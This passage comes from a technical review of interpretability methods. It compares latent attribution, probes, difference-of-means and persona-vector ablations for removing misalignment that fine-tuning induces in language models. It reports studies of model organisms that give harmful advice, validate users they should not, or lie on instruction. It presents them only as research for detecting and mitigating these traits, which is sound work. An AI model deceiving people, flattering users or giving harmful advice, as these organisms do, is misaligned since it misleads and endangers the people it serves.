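None of these scores measures what a latent does to the model's output. Gradients can estimate that. Let $L$ be the model's loss on a given answer, meaning the negative log-probability of that answer, and let $g$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to the activation $h$. Then $-g \cdot d_i$ estimates how much a small push along $d_i$ would raise the answer's log-probability. Tiwari and colleagues used a gradient ranking of this kind for truth-related latents. Attribution multiplies the gradient by the amount that an ablation would remove:

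$$L\big(h - f_i(h)\,d_i\big) - L(h) \approx -f_i(h)\,(g \cdot d_i).$$

A positive value means that ablating the latent should make the answer less likely. The calculation takes little compute because one backward pass gives $g$, and therefore the scores of all the latents.

| Score | Uses activation strength | Uses effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in mean activation | Yes | No |
| Trait text minus ordinary text | Yes | No |
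| Similarity to a probe or mean difference | No | No |
| Gradient alone | No | Yes |
| Attribution | Yes | Yes |

Suppose three latents are inactive on ordinary answers. On harmful answers, latent A has an activation of 10 but no effect on the answers' log-probability, latent B has an activation of 1 and raises the log-probability by 2 per unit, and latent C is inactive but would raise it by 5 per unit. Ranking by activation difference puts A first, by gradient C, and by attribution B. Only B is worth ablating, although C would be best for steering the model toward harmful answers.

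Latents like A and C seem to be common. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes. They scored latents on both and found that few scored high on both. Excluding latents with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times as effective.

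Using more of the top-ranked latents doesn't reliably make up for a poor scoring method. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B with between 100 and 1,500 latents, chosen by four activation-based scores. As the number of latents increased, success generally rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. They also kept the top 50 latents and added 50 drawn at random from the next 100, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of these sets beat the top 100, though the best result of 32 draws will be partly due to luck.

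Liu and colleagues also found low-ranked latents whose directions were close to the probe's, and attributed this to feature splitting. When they added the nearest neighbours of top-ranked latents, steering improved in every comparison, usually by one or two percentage points.

### Attribution in two misaligned models

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI tested latent attribution on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model had become broadly misaligned, but it still answered some prompts well on one attempt and badly on another. They collected 35 pairs of completions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt.

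Their score differs slightly from the formula above. It ignores the SAE's encoder and estimates the effect of returning the activation's whole component along $d_i$ to its average level. With $\bar h$ for the average activation over many prompts, the score at token $t$ is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\big((h_t - \bar h) \cdot d_i\big).$$

They averaged this score over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the aligned completion's average from the misaligned completion's. The prompt comes before both completions, so $h_t$ is the same for both and only the gradient differs. The difference therefore identifies content in the prompt's activations that favours the misaligned completion. It would miss a latent that stays at its average level until the answer begins.

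The formula also estimates the effect of projecting out $d_i$ rather than of ablating the latent, so a latent can score highly even if its value is zero.

Many of the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference were obviously connected to misalignment. The vocabulary words closest to their decoder directions included "outrage" for the top latent, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the fourth. Dupre la Tour and Mossing then steered the misaligned model away from each latent and a separate, aligned model towards it, and used GPT-5 to grade the answers. They did the same for the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models. More of the latents chosen by attribution could reduce or induce misalignment, and their average effect was larger in both directions.

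This is good evidence that attribution finds latents that are more useful for steering. However, the two lists came from different data, since the attribution list used completions labelled as aligned or misaligned, while the activation list compared two models without such labels. Some of the advantage could therefore come from the labels rather than the gradients. A direct comparison would compute both scores from the same labelled completions and then ablate the latents.

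In the other case study, the model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. Using 148 pairs of completions, attribution again produced a list with more effective latents and a larger average effect than the activation-difference list. The same latent came first in both studies and was also the strongest in either list at inducing both behaviours, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

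Dupre la Tour and Mossing call this latent "provocative". It activates on emotionally charged political argument, and steering towards it produces aggressive, incendiary text. Ablating it might reduce harmful advice, but that would not show that the latent specifically represents harmful advice. An experimenter would also have to check whether the model could still write heated prose when asked.

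### The gap between a probe and an intervention

Attribution is itself an approximation, so it needs checking against real interventions. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, did this and also proved how far a probe-based prediction can differ from the effect of an intervention. Let $F(H)$ be the log-probability of an answer, where $H$ contains the activations at every position after the first, and let $\Delta(H)$ be the change that the intervention makes. To first order, the average effect is

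$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\big].$$

A probe gives another prediction, $\rho$. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts the output from the activation's component along $d_i$ at the final token, then multiplies its slope by the average change in that component. Guo and colleagues prove that

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e.$$

The term $s$ arises because a slope fitted across prompts can differ from the model's sensitivity on each prompt. If $F(x) = x^3$ and the observed values of $x$ are $-1$ and $1$, the fitted line has slope 1, but the gradient at both points is 3.

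The term $c$ comes from parts of the activation that vary together. For example, if the activation is Jiang's $(y, y)$ and the output equals the second coordinate, a probe on the first coordinate has slope 1, but changing that coordinate doesn't affect the output. Feature splitting can produce this situation because related latents may fire together.

The last term, $e$, matters when the size of the change varies with the model's sensitivity. This is common in ablation because latents fire more strongly on some prompts than on others. Suppose $x$ is 0 or 2 with equal probability, $F(x) = x^2/4$, and the ablation sets $x$ to zero. Then the probe's prediction, $\rho$, is $-1/2$ and the gradient's, $\alpha$, is $-1$. The actual average effect is $-1/2$, so the probe happens to be right here and the gradient overestimates the size of the effect. The theorem gives only the distance from a first-order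 estimate, so a real ablation is needed to show which prediction is closer to the actual effect.

Guo and colleagues also prove, more generally, that observed activations and outputs can be used to determine how the output varies only along directions in which the activations vary. If an intervention moves the activation outside those directions, many functions fit the data equally well but give different effects. No score computed from the observations alone, such as a correlation, a difference of means or a probe weight, can be used to determine which function is correct. Computing a language model's gradient directly supplies the missing information.

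#### Latents that are silent where the probe reads

Their experiments used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE per model and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They first chose latents with FDFI, a statistical measure of feature importance that allows for correlated latents. In the GPT-2 and Gemma models, about a third of these latents had noticeable attributions when measured by ablation, while the probe predicted little or no effect.

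Nearly all of those latents never fired at the final token, the only position the probe read. Ablation removed them at earlier positions, where they influenced the answer through later layers. The probe predicts an effect of exactly zero for such a latent, however large the real effect is. The same could happen with a trait if a latent responded to the user's request and the experimenter checked only the last token before the answer.

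For single-latent ablations, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer became more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect. The probe was correct in 17% to 35%. This is below the 50% expected from random guessing, but Guo and colleagues counted every prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the final token.

A latent's rank can be a misleading guide to its effect. When Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people commonly speak in Turkey, it gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first raised this to 0.353. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although it changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

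#### Ablations on held-out prompts

Guo and colleagues compared selection rules on 28 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they chose sets of up to ten latents using four fifths of the task's evaluation prompts and ablated them on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. Only the FDFI ranking came from a separate set of prompts. The table gives the advantage of attribution-selected sets, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

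| Attribution compared with | Combinations where attribution had the larger effect | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 28 of 28 | 0.95 |
| Rank test | 28 of 28 | 0.93 |
| Difference of class means | 24 of 28 | 0.72 |
| Probe coefficient | 28 of 28 | 1.06 |
| FDFI | 23 of 28 | 0.49 |

Ablating the latents chosen by probe coefficient had almost no effect, probably because those latents rarely fired on the held-out prompts. Ablating latents chosen by attribution still worked better than ablating those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient after Guo and colleagues adjusted for how much each ablation changed the activations.

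The difference of class means is the rule closest to the trait-versus-ordinary score, and the advantage over it is less certain. On Gemma-2-2B the two rules were nearly equal, and the overall advantage was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage over FDFI was not significant even without the correction. Guo and colleagues designed this comparison after seeing their other results, and it measures the size of an effect on a known answer. In a fine-tuned model, the latents with the largest effect on an answer might be ones the model needs for all fluent text.

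Attribution also becomes less reliable as interventions get stronger. Guo and colleagues checked how often the latent it ranked first among the FDFI-selected candidates also had the largest steering response. This happened in all 28 combinations for small pushes, in 16 when the push equalled the latent's maximum activation, and in 5 at five times that maximum, where random choice would average about 3. A latent chosen by attribution may therefore be a good candidate for ablation but not the best one for strong steering.

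#### Gradients of the wrong output

Attribution can also fail because the experimenter explains a probe's output instead of the model's. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews from GPT-2 Small's latents. They used three attribution methods to rank the latents by their influence on the probes' classifications. For a nonlinear probe, the three rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80.

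Attribution agreed much less with the language model's behavior. Xie and Al-Moubayed steered with each of 116 latents and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Attribution had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of this change and did not predict its direction. All three methods describe the same probe, so their agreement with each other is weak evidence of how GPT-2 uses the latents.

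They also edited sentences to add or remove sentiment and checked whether attribution could find the latents whose activations had changed. It succeeded fairly often when they added a sentiment clause (a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but not when they deleted a sentiment word (0.52). Ablation has a similar problem with protective latents that have been silenced.

### Latents that track words

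A latent can also separate two kinds of text very well without representing the difference that the experimenter cares about. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined latents that seem to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they compared each latent's peak activation on step-by-step solutions with its peak activation on ordinary web text, and selected the 100 latents with the largest Cohen's $d$.

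They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each latent into the ordinary text. Words such as "wait" should not be enough to activate a latent that represents reasoning, but the inserted words activated 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. For each remaining latent, Gemini 3 Pro wrote non-reasoning text that might activate it, and paraphrased real reasoning in ways that might keep it from activating. None of the 248 latents tested this way met the criteria for a genuine reasoning latent.

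Sparsity is one possible explanation. Suppose a kind of text always contains a cue of strength 1 along one direction, plus other content of total length 1 that varies randomly over 100 further directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 along each. If the SAE's penalty reduces every value by 0.3 and sets values below 0.3 to zero, the cue keeps a value of 0.7. Ma and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, on average, less than 0.3% of the other content's squared length remains.

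A difference-of-means vector would not solve the problem in this example, because the varied content averages to zero and only the cue remains in the mean. It would have an advantage over latents only if that content had a small but consistent average in many directions.

The tests were strict, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each latent. A latent that responds to "wait" could still take part in reasoning, and the results don't rule out a representation spread over many latents. In a small steering test on one model, strengthening two of the top three latents cut accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 38% to 14% for one and 20% for the other. These latents clearly affect the model, but the test cannot distinguish damage to reasoning from general damage.

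The same mistake is possible with a fine-tuned trait. If bad medical advice tends to be short and confident, a latent for confident phrasing may increase in activation more than any latent for harmful intent. Ablating it could make the answers more hesitant without making them safer. An experimenter can check for this by inserting the words that most strongly activate the latent into harmless answers and rewriting harmful answers in a different style.

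### Reporting the selection and the test

A failed latent ablation is hard to interpret unless the researchers report which examples and which score they used to choose the latents. The choice of contrast affects latents just as it affects difference-of-means vectors, so a comparison of the two methods should use the same examples for both.

The number of latents ablated also affects the result. Ablating one latent tests whether the trait depends on that latent alone, while ablating 100 could damage the model in unrelated ways. Reporting results for several set sizes shows whether the trait weakens gradually or only after enough related latents are ablated. A random set used for comparison should contain the same number of latents as the chosen set, and they should fire about as often and as strongly, as in Hoang and colleagues' control.

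Researchers also need to report which tokens they scored the latents at and which tokens they ablated them at. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed attribution at the last token only, and their scores predicted the effects of steering better when they steered at that token alone than at every token. The same mismatch would arise with a trait if an experimenter chose latents on the user's prompt but ablated them only during the answer.

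Finally, the test questions must differ from those used for selection. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 30% of the time, and an experimenter separately ablates 1,000 latents that have no effect on that rate, scoring 100 answers for each. The lowest rate will be about 16% by chance alone, so ablating a useless latent will seem to remove nearly half of the trait. On new questions, the rate would return to about 30%. Wang and colleagues ranked their latents and measured steering on the same 44 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain their results because the latents had consistent effects across several fine-tuned models. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 for evaluation, after removing ten evaluation prompts that also appeared in the selection set.

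## Experiments with difference-of-means directions in fine-tuned models

The experimenter chooses which texts to compare, which tokens to average over and which layer to use. These choices determine what a difference-of-means vector contains, even though there is no dictionary of latents to choose from.

### How topic and style get into the vector

Suppose harmful intent adds 1 unit along a direction $t$ to every harmful answer, and any mention of crime adds 4 units along a perpendicular direction $c$. If 60% of the harmful answers mention crime and 10% of the ordinary ones do, then

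$$v = t + (0.6 - 0.1)\times 4\,c = t + 2c.$$

Only a fifth of this vector's squared length comes from the trait. Projecting the vector out of a harmful answer that does not mention crime turns $t$ into $0.8t - 0.4c$, which leaves 80% of the trait. Projecting it out of a harmless news report about a burglary removes most of the crime content. The crime component of the vector therefore makes the ablation less complete and less specific.

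Subtracting one model's activations from another's captures different unwanted information. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after narrow fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write text similar in format and content to the fine-tuning data. If a model is fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the difference vector may therefore represent medical advice in general as well as the harmfulness of that advice.

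The unrelated change that leaks into a difference-of-means vector can also be much larger than the trait. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on either insecure or secure code and measured how the average activation shifted. In the chat models, this shift had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 to 0.80 with the direction back towards the base model, whether the code was insecure or secure. In the model that became misaligned, the shift's cosine similarity with a persona direction (the mean activation on misaligned responses minus the mean on aligned ones) was only 0.11.

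The squared cosine with a direction is the share of the movement's squared length along that direction. By this measure, at least 56% of the movement was towards the base model and about 1% was along the persona direction. A between-model vector would consist mostly of a change that the secure-code models share. However, the misaligned model gave misaligned answers only about 3.4% of the time, and the persona's share could be larger in a model with a stronger trait.

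One remedy is to subtract a second difference, the average difference between the base and fine-tuned models on harmless questions. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) tests this on three pairs of open-weight models, each a base model and its chat-trained version. On harmful requests, the main direction of the difference between the two models had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.37 with the chat model's refusal direction. Part of the difference came from formatting, because the chat model read each request inside chat markers and the base model read plain text, but giving both models the same markers hardly changed the cosines. They rose only when Nakamura also subtracted the harmless-question difference, reaching 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma.

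Some algebra shows what the second subtraction removes. Let $\bar h_M(T)$ be the original model's mean activation on prompts that should bring out the behaviour, let $O$ be the ordinary prompts, and let $M'$ be the fine-tuned model. Then

$$[\bar h_{M'}(T) - \bar h_M(T)] - [\bar h_{M'}(O) - \bar h_M(O)] = [\bar h_{M'}(T) - \bar h_{M'}(O)] - [\bar h_M(T) - \bar h_M(O)].$$

The left side cancels changes that fine-tuning made on all prompts alike, and the right side cancels differences between the two sets that both models represent in the same way, such as their topics. This method suits refusal, which only harmful requests trigger. It suits a broad persona less well, because if the persona is equally active on every prompt, it shifts both sets by the same amount, and subtracting one set's mean from the other's removes it too.

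### Tokens, layers and stability

An average over response tokens is computed from text the model has already written, so it includes the wording of the answer. The activation at the last prompt token comes just before the model starts to answer, so it cannot include that wording, but it can include anything about the prompt.

Ali Jalal-Kamali's *From Behavior to Mechanism* studies a natural behaviour of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rather than a fine-tuned trait. The model asked for clarification instead of answering on 42 of 100 prompts that requested mildly objectionable content, such as a message with an unkind premise. Jalal-Kamali calls these responses derails, and computed the mean activation at the last prompt token on the prompts that led to derails minus the mean on the others.

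Some of that difference comes from the prompts. A probe on the 70B model's activations predicted derails with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. A probe on a 1B Llama model that was given the same prompts but wrote none of the responses reached 0.72. Derails tend to follow ambiguous prompts, and even a small model represents ambiguity, so the larger model's vector probably also contains some information about prompt ambiguity.

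The probe's accuracy also depended on the layer. It was 0.63 at the first layer and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. Jalal-Kamali took the vector from layer 40, where the distinction was already clear and an intervention could still affect the remaining half of the network.

A vector computed from few examples may also contain noise. Jalal-Kamali computed the difference of means separately on each half of the prompts, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Directions from ridge-regularized linear fits, which penalize large weights, had a similarity of only 0.29. Yet the two methods separated unseen prompts about equally well. With 8,192 dimensions and 50 examples, many different weight vectors fit the labels, so a small change in the data can greatly change the resulting vector.

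The cosine between halves gives a rough estimate of the noise. Suppose each half yields the true difference $v$ plus an independent error whose squared length is $r$ times that of $v$. In high dimensions the two errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to $v$, so

$$\cos(\hat v_1, \hat v_2) \approx \frac{1}{1+r}, \qquad \cos(\hat v_1, v) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r}}.$$

A cosine of 0.82 between halves implies that $r$ is about 0.22 and that each half's vector has a cosine of about 0.91 with the true difference. Pooling all 100 prompts would halve $r$ and raise the latter cosine to about 0.95. But a stable vector can still contain a leak, because a topic difference between the groups will appear in both halves.

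### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a general method for building these contrasts. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the method as prompting a model to exhibit a trait, prompting it to suppress the trait, and taking the difference between its activations in the two conditions as the vector.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) averages only over responses that pass a filter, and tests the resulting vectors against two controls of the same length. One is a random direction, and the other is the difference of means recomputed after flipping each example's label with probability one half. At five training checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3, steering with either control hardly changed the trait, while the real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large. The shuffled control shows that an arbitrary division of the data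 is not enough to produce the effect. It does not rule out a topic leak, because shuffling also removes any link between label and topic.

The standard procedure can also fail to yield a usable direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found this for some traits, presumably because the model would not express them when told to. A persona vector from a related fine-tuned model could recover the direction. This supports computing the vector from the model organism, which shows the trait without being prompted to.

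Researchers track fine-tuning by projecting the change in mean activation onto a persona vector. They can keep either the model that reads the text or the text itself the same. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) did both. In the first test, one unmodified chat model read the answers of several fine-tuned models, and the researchers projected its activations onto seven persona vectors. Models trained by imitation had large shifts, while models trained with two other approaches stayed within about 0.3 of the starting point on every trait. Because the activations all came from the unmodified model, this test would miss any internal change in a fine-tuned model that did not affect its answers.

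In the second test, the original and fine-tuned models read the same text. For one fine-tuned model, the average shift in activations had a cosine of 0.39 with the shift that labels in the prompt produced in the original model. For two other training methods, the cosine was about zero. This test can reveal internal changes, but the text may not be what the fine-tuned model would write. Neither projection shows that the measured change caused the behaviour.

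According to *Where is the Mind?*, Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to control the changes that narrow fine-tuning causes. Subtracting a persona vector while the model writes can counter the trait, but it also alters answers unrelated to the trait. General ability therefore needs its own test, such as questions about facts or arithmetic, because a coherence score is not enough to measure it.

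### Several directions instead of one

Persona vectors are usually computed by comparing responses that differ in wording as well as in the trait. Nadaf avoids this by giving the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response tokens twice, once after a description of the writer as reckless and once after a description of the writer as cautious. For each of four fields (medicine, finance, sport and code), Nadaf computed 288 difference vectors from 12 pairs of descriptions and 24 layers. Nadaf then kept the four perpendicular directions that capture the most of the vectors' total squared length, rather than averaging the vectors into one direction, so the result can include content that varies between descriptions or layers.

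To compare the subspaces from two fields, Nadaf calculated

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos^2\theta_i,$$

where $k$ is the number of directions and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the best-matching directions of the two subspaces. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space score 4/5,120 on average, or 0.00078. The persona subspaces scored 0.513, with every pair of fields between 0.479 and 0.545.

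The high overlap does not by itself show that the shared content is a persona. When Nadaf repeated the procedure with style descriptions, such as formal and casual, the overlap across fields was even higher, at 0.801. Nadaf's explanation is that formal writing looks much the same in any field.

Comparing persona with style directly is a better check for a style leak. Nadaf combined the four fields into an eight-dimensional persona subspace and an eight-dimensional style subspace, and their overlap was 0.182. About 82% of the persona subspace therefore lies outside the style subspace. The overlap is still more than 100 times that expected by chance, so the contrast has not completely eliminated style. The persona subspace's overlap with topic was 0.097.

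The persona subspace could also contain the model's general assistant character. One description was of a writer giving "carefully cautious and helpful guidance", which is close to how assistants are trained to behave in chat, and the subspace's average cosine with a separately measured assistant direction was 0.565. Nadaf checked whether this overlap explained the result of the main experiment, which removed the subspace while the model was being trained on bad advice.

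### Removing the subspace during fine-tuning

Nadaf extracted a separate subspace of up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Throughout fine-tuning, Nadaf replaced the activation $h$ at each token with the projection $h' = h - QQ^\top h$, where the columns of $Q$ are that layer's extracted directions. The same projection applies to the gradients, so training cannot change earlier layers through the removed directions. After fine-tuning, Nadaf tested the model with the projection turned off.

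Fine-tuning on harmful advice made 27.7% of answers misaligned without the projection. With the projection, none of 2,100 answers from three training runs was misaligned, and average coherence rose from 86 to 96. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. The rate also stayed at zero when Nadaf first made the persona subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction, so overlap with that direction does not explain the effect.

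Nadaf acknowledges a weakness in the random control. A random four-dimensional subspace contains very little of a typical activation, while the persona subspace contains much more. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the effect comes from removing the persona subspace's particular content or from removing any content the model uses heavily. A fairer control would remove an unrelated subspace that contains an equal share of the activations.

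The projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The rate of bad advice within the training field fell from 90.2% to zero. Before the experiment, Nadaf had set a test of specificity that required this rate to stay within 5 percentage points of its usual level, so the projection failed the test.

This collapse is not independent evidence, because both rates come from the same alignment score. The cut-off is 50 for bad advice in the training field and 30 for the other rate, so anything that raises alignment scores everywhere will lower both. A model trained on good advice under the projection kept its narrow behaviour perfectly, but this also follows from the scoring, because the model only needs to give aligned answers to count as keeping that behaviour.

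The subspace may represent the broad trait or something the model needs to play any reckless character, including a reckless financial adviser. Asking the model to portray a bad character and scoring how well it does so would distinguish the two, but Nadaf did not run this test. By comparison, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalties on SAE latents left most of the narrow behaviour in place.

The projection was on during training but off during testing, which allows another explanation. The model may have learned to give bad advice only while the subspace was missing, and turning the projection off may have restored a cautious influence that overrode what it had learned. Testing the same model with the projection still on would show whether the bad advice returns.

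Misalignment did not return with more training in Nadaf's experiment. After a second pass through the data, 0.024% of answers were misaligned when the projection was used, compared with 25.3% without it. Nadaf contrasts this with Chen and colleagues' attempt to penalize movement along a trait direction, which failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. The penalties on SAE latents also lost much of their effect after a second pass. A full projection may be harder to work around, but these studies used different models and data.

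Nadaf also applied the projection to the weight updates, so that fine-tuning could not change the weights along the subspace. This had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% in the control for that experiment. The directions that carry a trait in the activations may differ from those in which training changes the weights, so a failed weight edit does not show that the activation subspace is irrelevant.

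### Steering during fine-tuning

Subtracting a fixed vector during training can have the opposite effect to projecting it out. Suppose the component along $\hat v$ starts at zero, and fine-tuning adjusts the earlier layers until the later layers receive a component of 4. If an experimenter subtracts 3 at every token during training, the earlier layers have to learn to produce 7. When the experimenter stops subtracting after training, the later layers receive the full 7.

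| Intervention during training | Component later layers receive | Component after the intervention ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Project out $\hat v$ | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Add 3 | 4 | 1 |

Adding the trait vector during fine-tuning reduces what the model learns, because the vector already supplies part of the change that training would otherwise produce. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Chen and colleagues used this method to prevent models from acquiring traits, steering along the persona vector during fine-tuning to cancel the training pressure in that direction.

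Drake and Eberstadt observed the opposite case when they trained a model on bad medical advice. Steering away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%, and the result held over three training runs. Random directions of the same length left the rate at or below its usual level. The increase fits the account in the table and is also evidence that the direction matters to training. It does not show that the model became more misaligned without the persona component, because the subtraction did not set that component to zero.

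### Ablating the finished model

Nadaf also ablated the subspace in a published model organism that had already learned the trait, with no projection during training. Projecting out the subspace while the model wrote its answers reduced misalignment from 27.9% to 17.7%, a relative reduction of 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Misalignment was 28.2% when a random subspace was projected out instead.

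Intervening on the subspace during training prevented all misalignment, but ablating the same subspace afterwards removed only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf suggests that the finished model may also express the trait through other components, or that ablation at inference may be weaker than the intervention during training. One reason to suspect the second is that the ablation acted at only three layers, so later layers could add the removed component back.

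However, the operation was strong enough in a simpler case. When Nadaf applied it to a model organism built from a single steering direction, none of 2,800 answers were misaligned. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many parts of the model, and the subspace came from the original model's response to descriptions of a writer. The subspace may therefore miss directions that matter only after fine-tuning.

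Drake and Eberstadt obtained a somewhat larger effect than Nadaf by ablating a direction taken from the misaligned model itself. Misalignment fell by about half, from 21% to 10%. Nadaf's interval is wide enough that the two results may not really differ, and the studies also used different models and training methods. A substantial part of the trait remained in both studies.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether the persona direction was sufficient to cause misalignment by transferring it to another model that shared only its pre-training with the first. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but the method can be used to test a direction from a model that represents a persona without expressing it.

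In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablating the layer-40 direction at every layer removed more of the behaviour. Derails fell from 21 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other, reductions of 57% and 78%. Each half's direction came from the other half's prompts, so no example was used for both fitting and testing.

Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 derails, so it barely affected the model's choice between answering and asking for clarification. The control is more convincing because this ablation still changed the wording of more than four fifths of the responses. The difference-of-means direction probably encodes prompt ambiguity, so ablating it might work partly by making an ambiguous request seem clear. The study shows that a difference of means from 50 prompts can be stable and causally important, but it does not show how well the method works for a trait that fine-tuning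 created.

### Subtracting a between-model difference

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used constant subtraction instead of ablation. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, which accepts images as well as text, on about 1,500 pictures of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. They then asked it questions about unrelated pictures, three times each. A judge scored each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100, and they kept the worst score for each question. The average rose from 1.4 in the original model to 70.7 after fine-tuning.

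Their vector $c$ was the fine-tuned model's mean activation minus the original model's over a set of prompts, and they subtracted $\alpha c$ as the model wrote. The score at three strengths depended on the layer:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| 1.1 | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| 1.7 | 50.4 | 69.1 |

Stronger subtraction continued to help at layer 20, but at layer 25 the higher strength undid nearly all of the improvement. Gulati and Raval think this happened because it damaged the model's coherence. Someone who tried only layer 25 at strength 1.7 would have concluded that the mean difference had almost nothing to do with the trait.

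The natural reference point for the strengths is $\alpha = 1$. *Where is the Mind?* notes that fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector to the residual stream. If fine-tuning did only that, and the vector were the same at every token, subtracting $c$ with $\alpha = 1$ would restore the original activations exactly. A score of 55 at a strength of 1.1 suggests that much of the trait comes from changes that vary between prompts or tokens, or from changes in later layers. But $c$ may also be a poor estimate of the shift on the tokens in the model's answers.

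Keeping the worst of three answers also makes an intervention look less effective. If each answer is harmful with probability 50%, at least one of three will be harmful 87.5% of the time. Halving the probability to 25% lowers that figure only to 58%. The best steering result, a fall from 70.7 to 50.4, may therefore correspond to a larger improvement in the typical answer. Fine-tuning the model again on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated field reduced the score further, to 40.8, but also left much of the misalignment.

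## Tests of both methods on the same model

Studies of latents and studies of difference-of-means directions usually differ in the model, the judge, the questions and the layer, and any of these could produce a gap between their results. A fair comparison needs both ablations on one model, at the same layer, scored on the same answers. Tiwari and colleagues come closest, having removed a truth direction and several sets of latents from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. However, they studied lying on instruction rather than a fine-tuned trait, and they obtained their direction from a regression rather than a plain difference of means.

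### A truth direction and sixteen latents

Tiwari and colleagues showed the model factual statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, along with their negations. They told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". The model didn't lie consistently. About 40% of its answers were correct, and in one sample of 800 statements it answered "True" 710 times.

To find the direction, they took layer 20 activations at the last token before the answer, regressed them on whether the statement was true and whether it was negated, and kept the part of the fit for truth. If true and false statements are equally common among both plain and negated statements, this part is parallel to the difference of means between true and false statements. Otherwise, the regression corrects for the imbalance, while a plain difference of means would include some of the effect of negation.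 The experiment is therefore quite informative about difference-of-means directions. Used as a classifier, the direction scored a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time.

The measure of behaviour was the model's preference for one answer over the other,

$$M(x) = \operatorname{logit}(\text{True}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{False}),$$

where a logit is the score a model gives a possible next token. An answer flips when an ablation changes the sign of $M$. The table gives averages over five runs of 600 statements each. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

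| Removed at layer 20 | Answers flipped | Change in the component along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% | 100%, by definition |
| 16 latents chosen with activation strength | 17.6% | 40% |
| 16 latents high in both direction and gradient rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| 16 latents closest to the direction | 6.1% | 16% |
| 16 latents with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 6% |
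| 16 random latents | 0.8% | 0.2% |

To take activation strength into account when choosing latents, Tiwari and colleagues gave each latent a weight between 0 and 1 and trained the weights so that the weighted sum of the contributions $f_i(h)\,(d_i \cdot w)$ reproduced $h \cdot w$, where $w$ is the truth direction. A penalty favoured using few latents. Ablating the 16 latents with the highest weights, out of 16,384 in the dictionary, flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction. Only three of these were also among the 16 latents closest to the direction.

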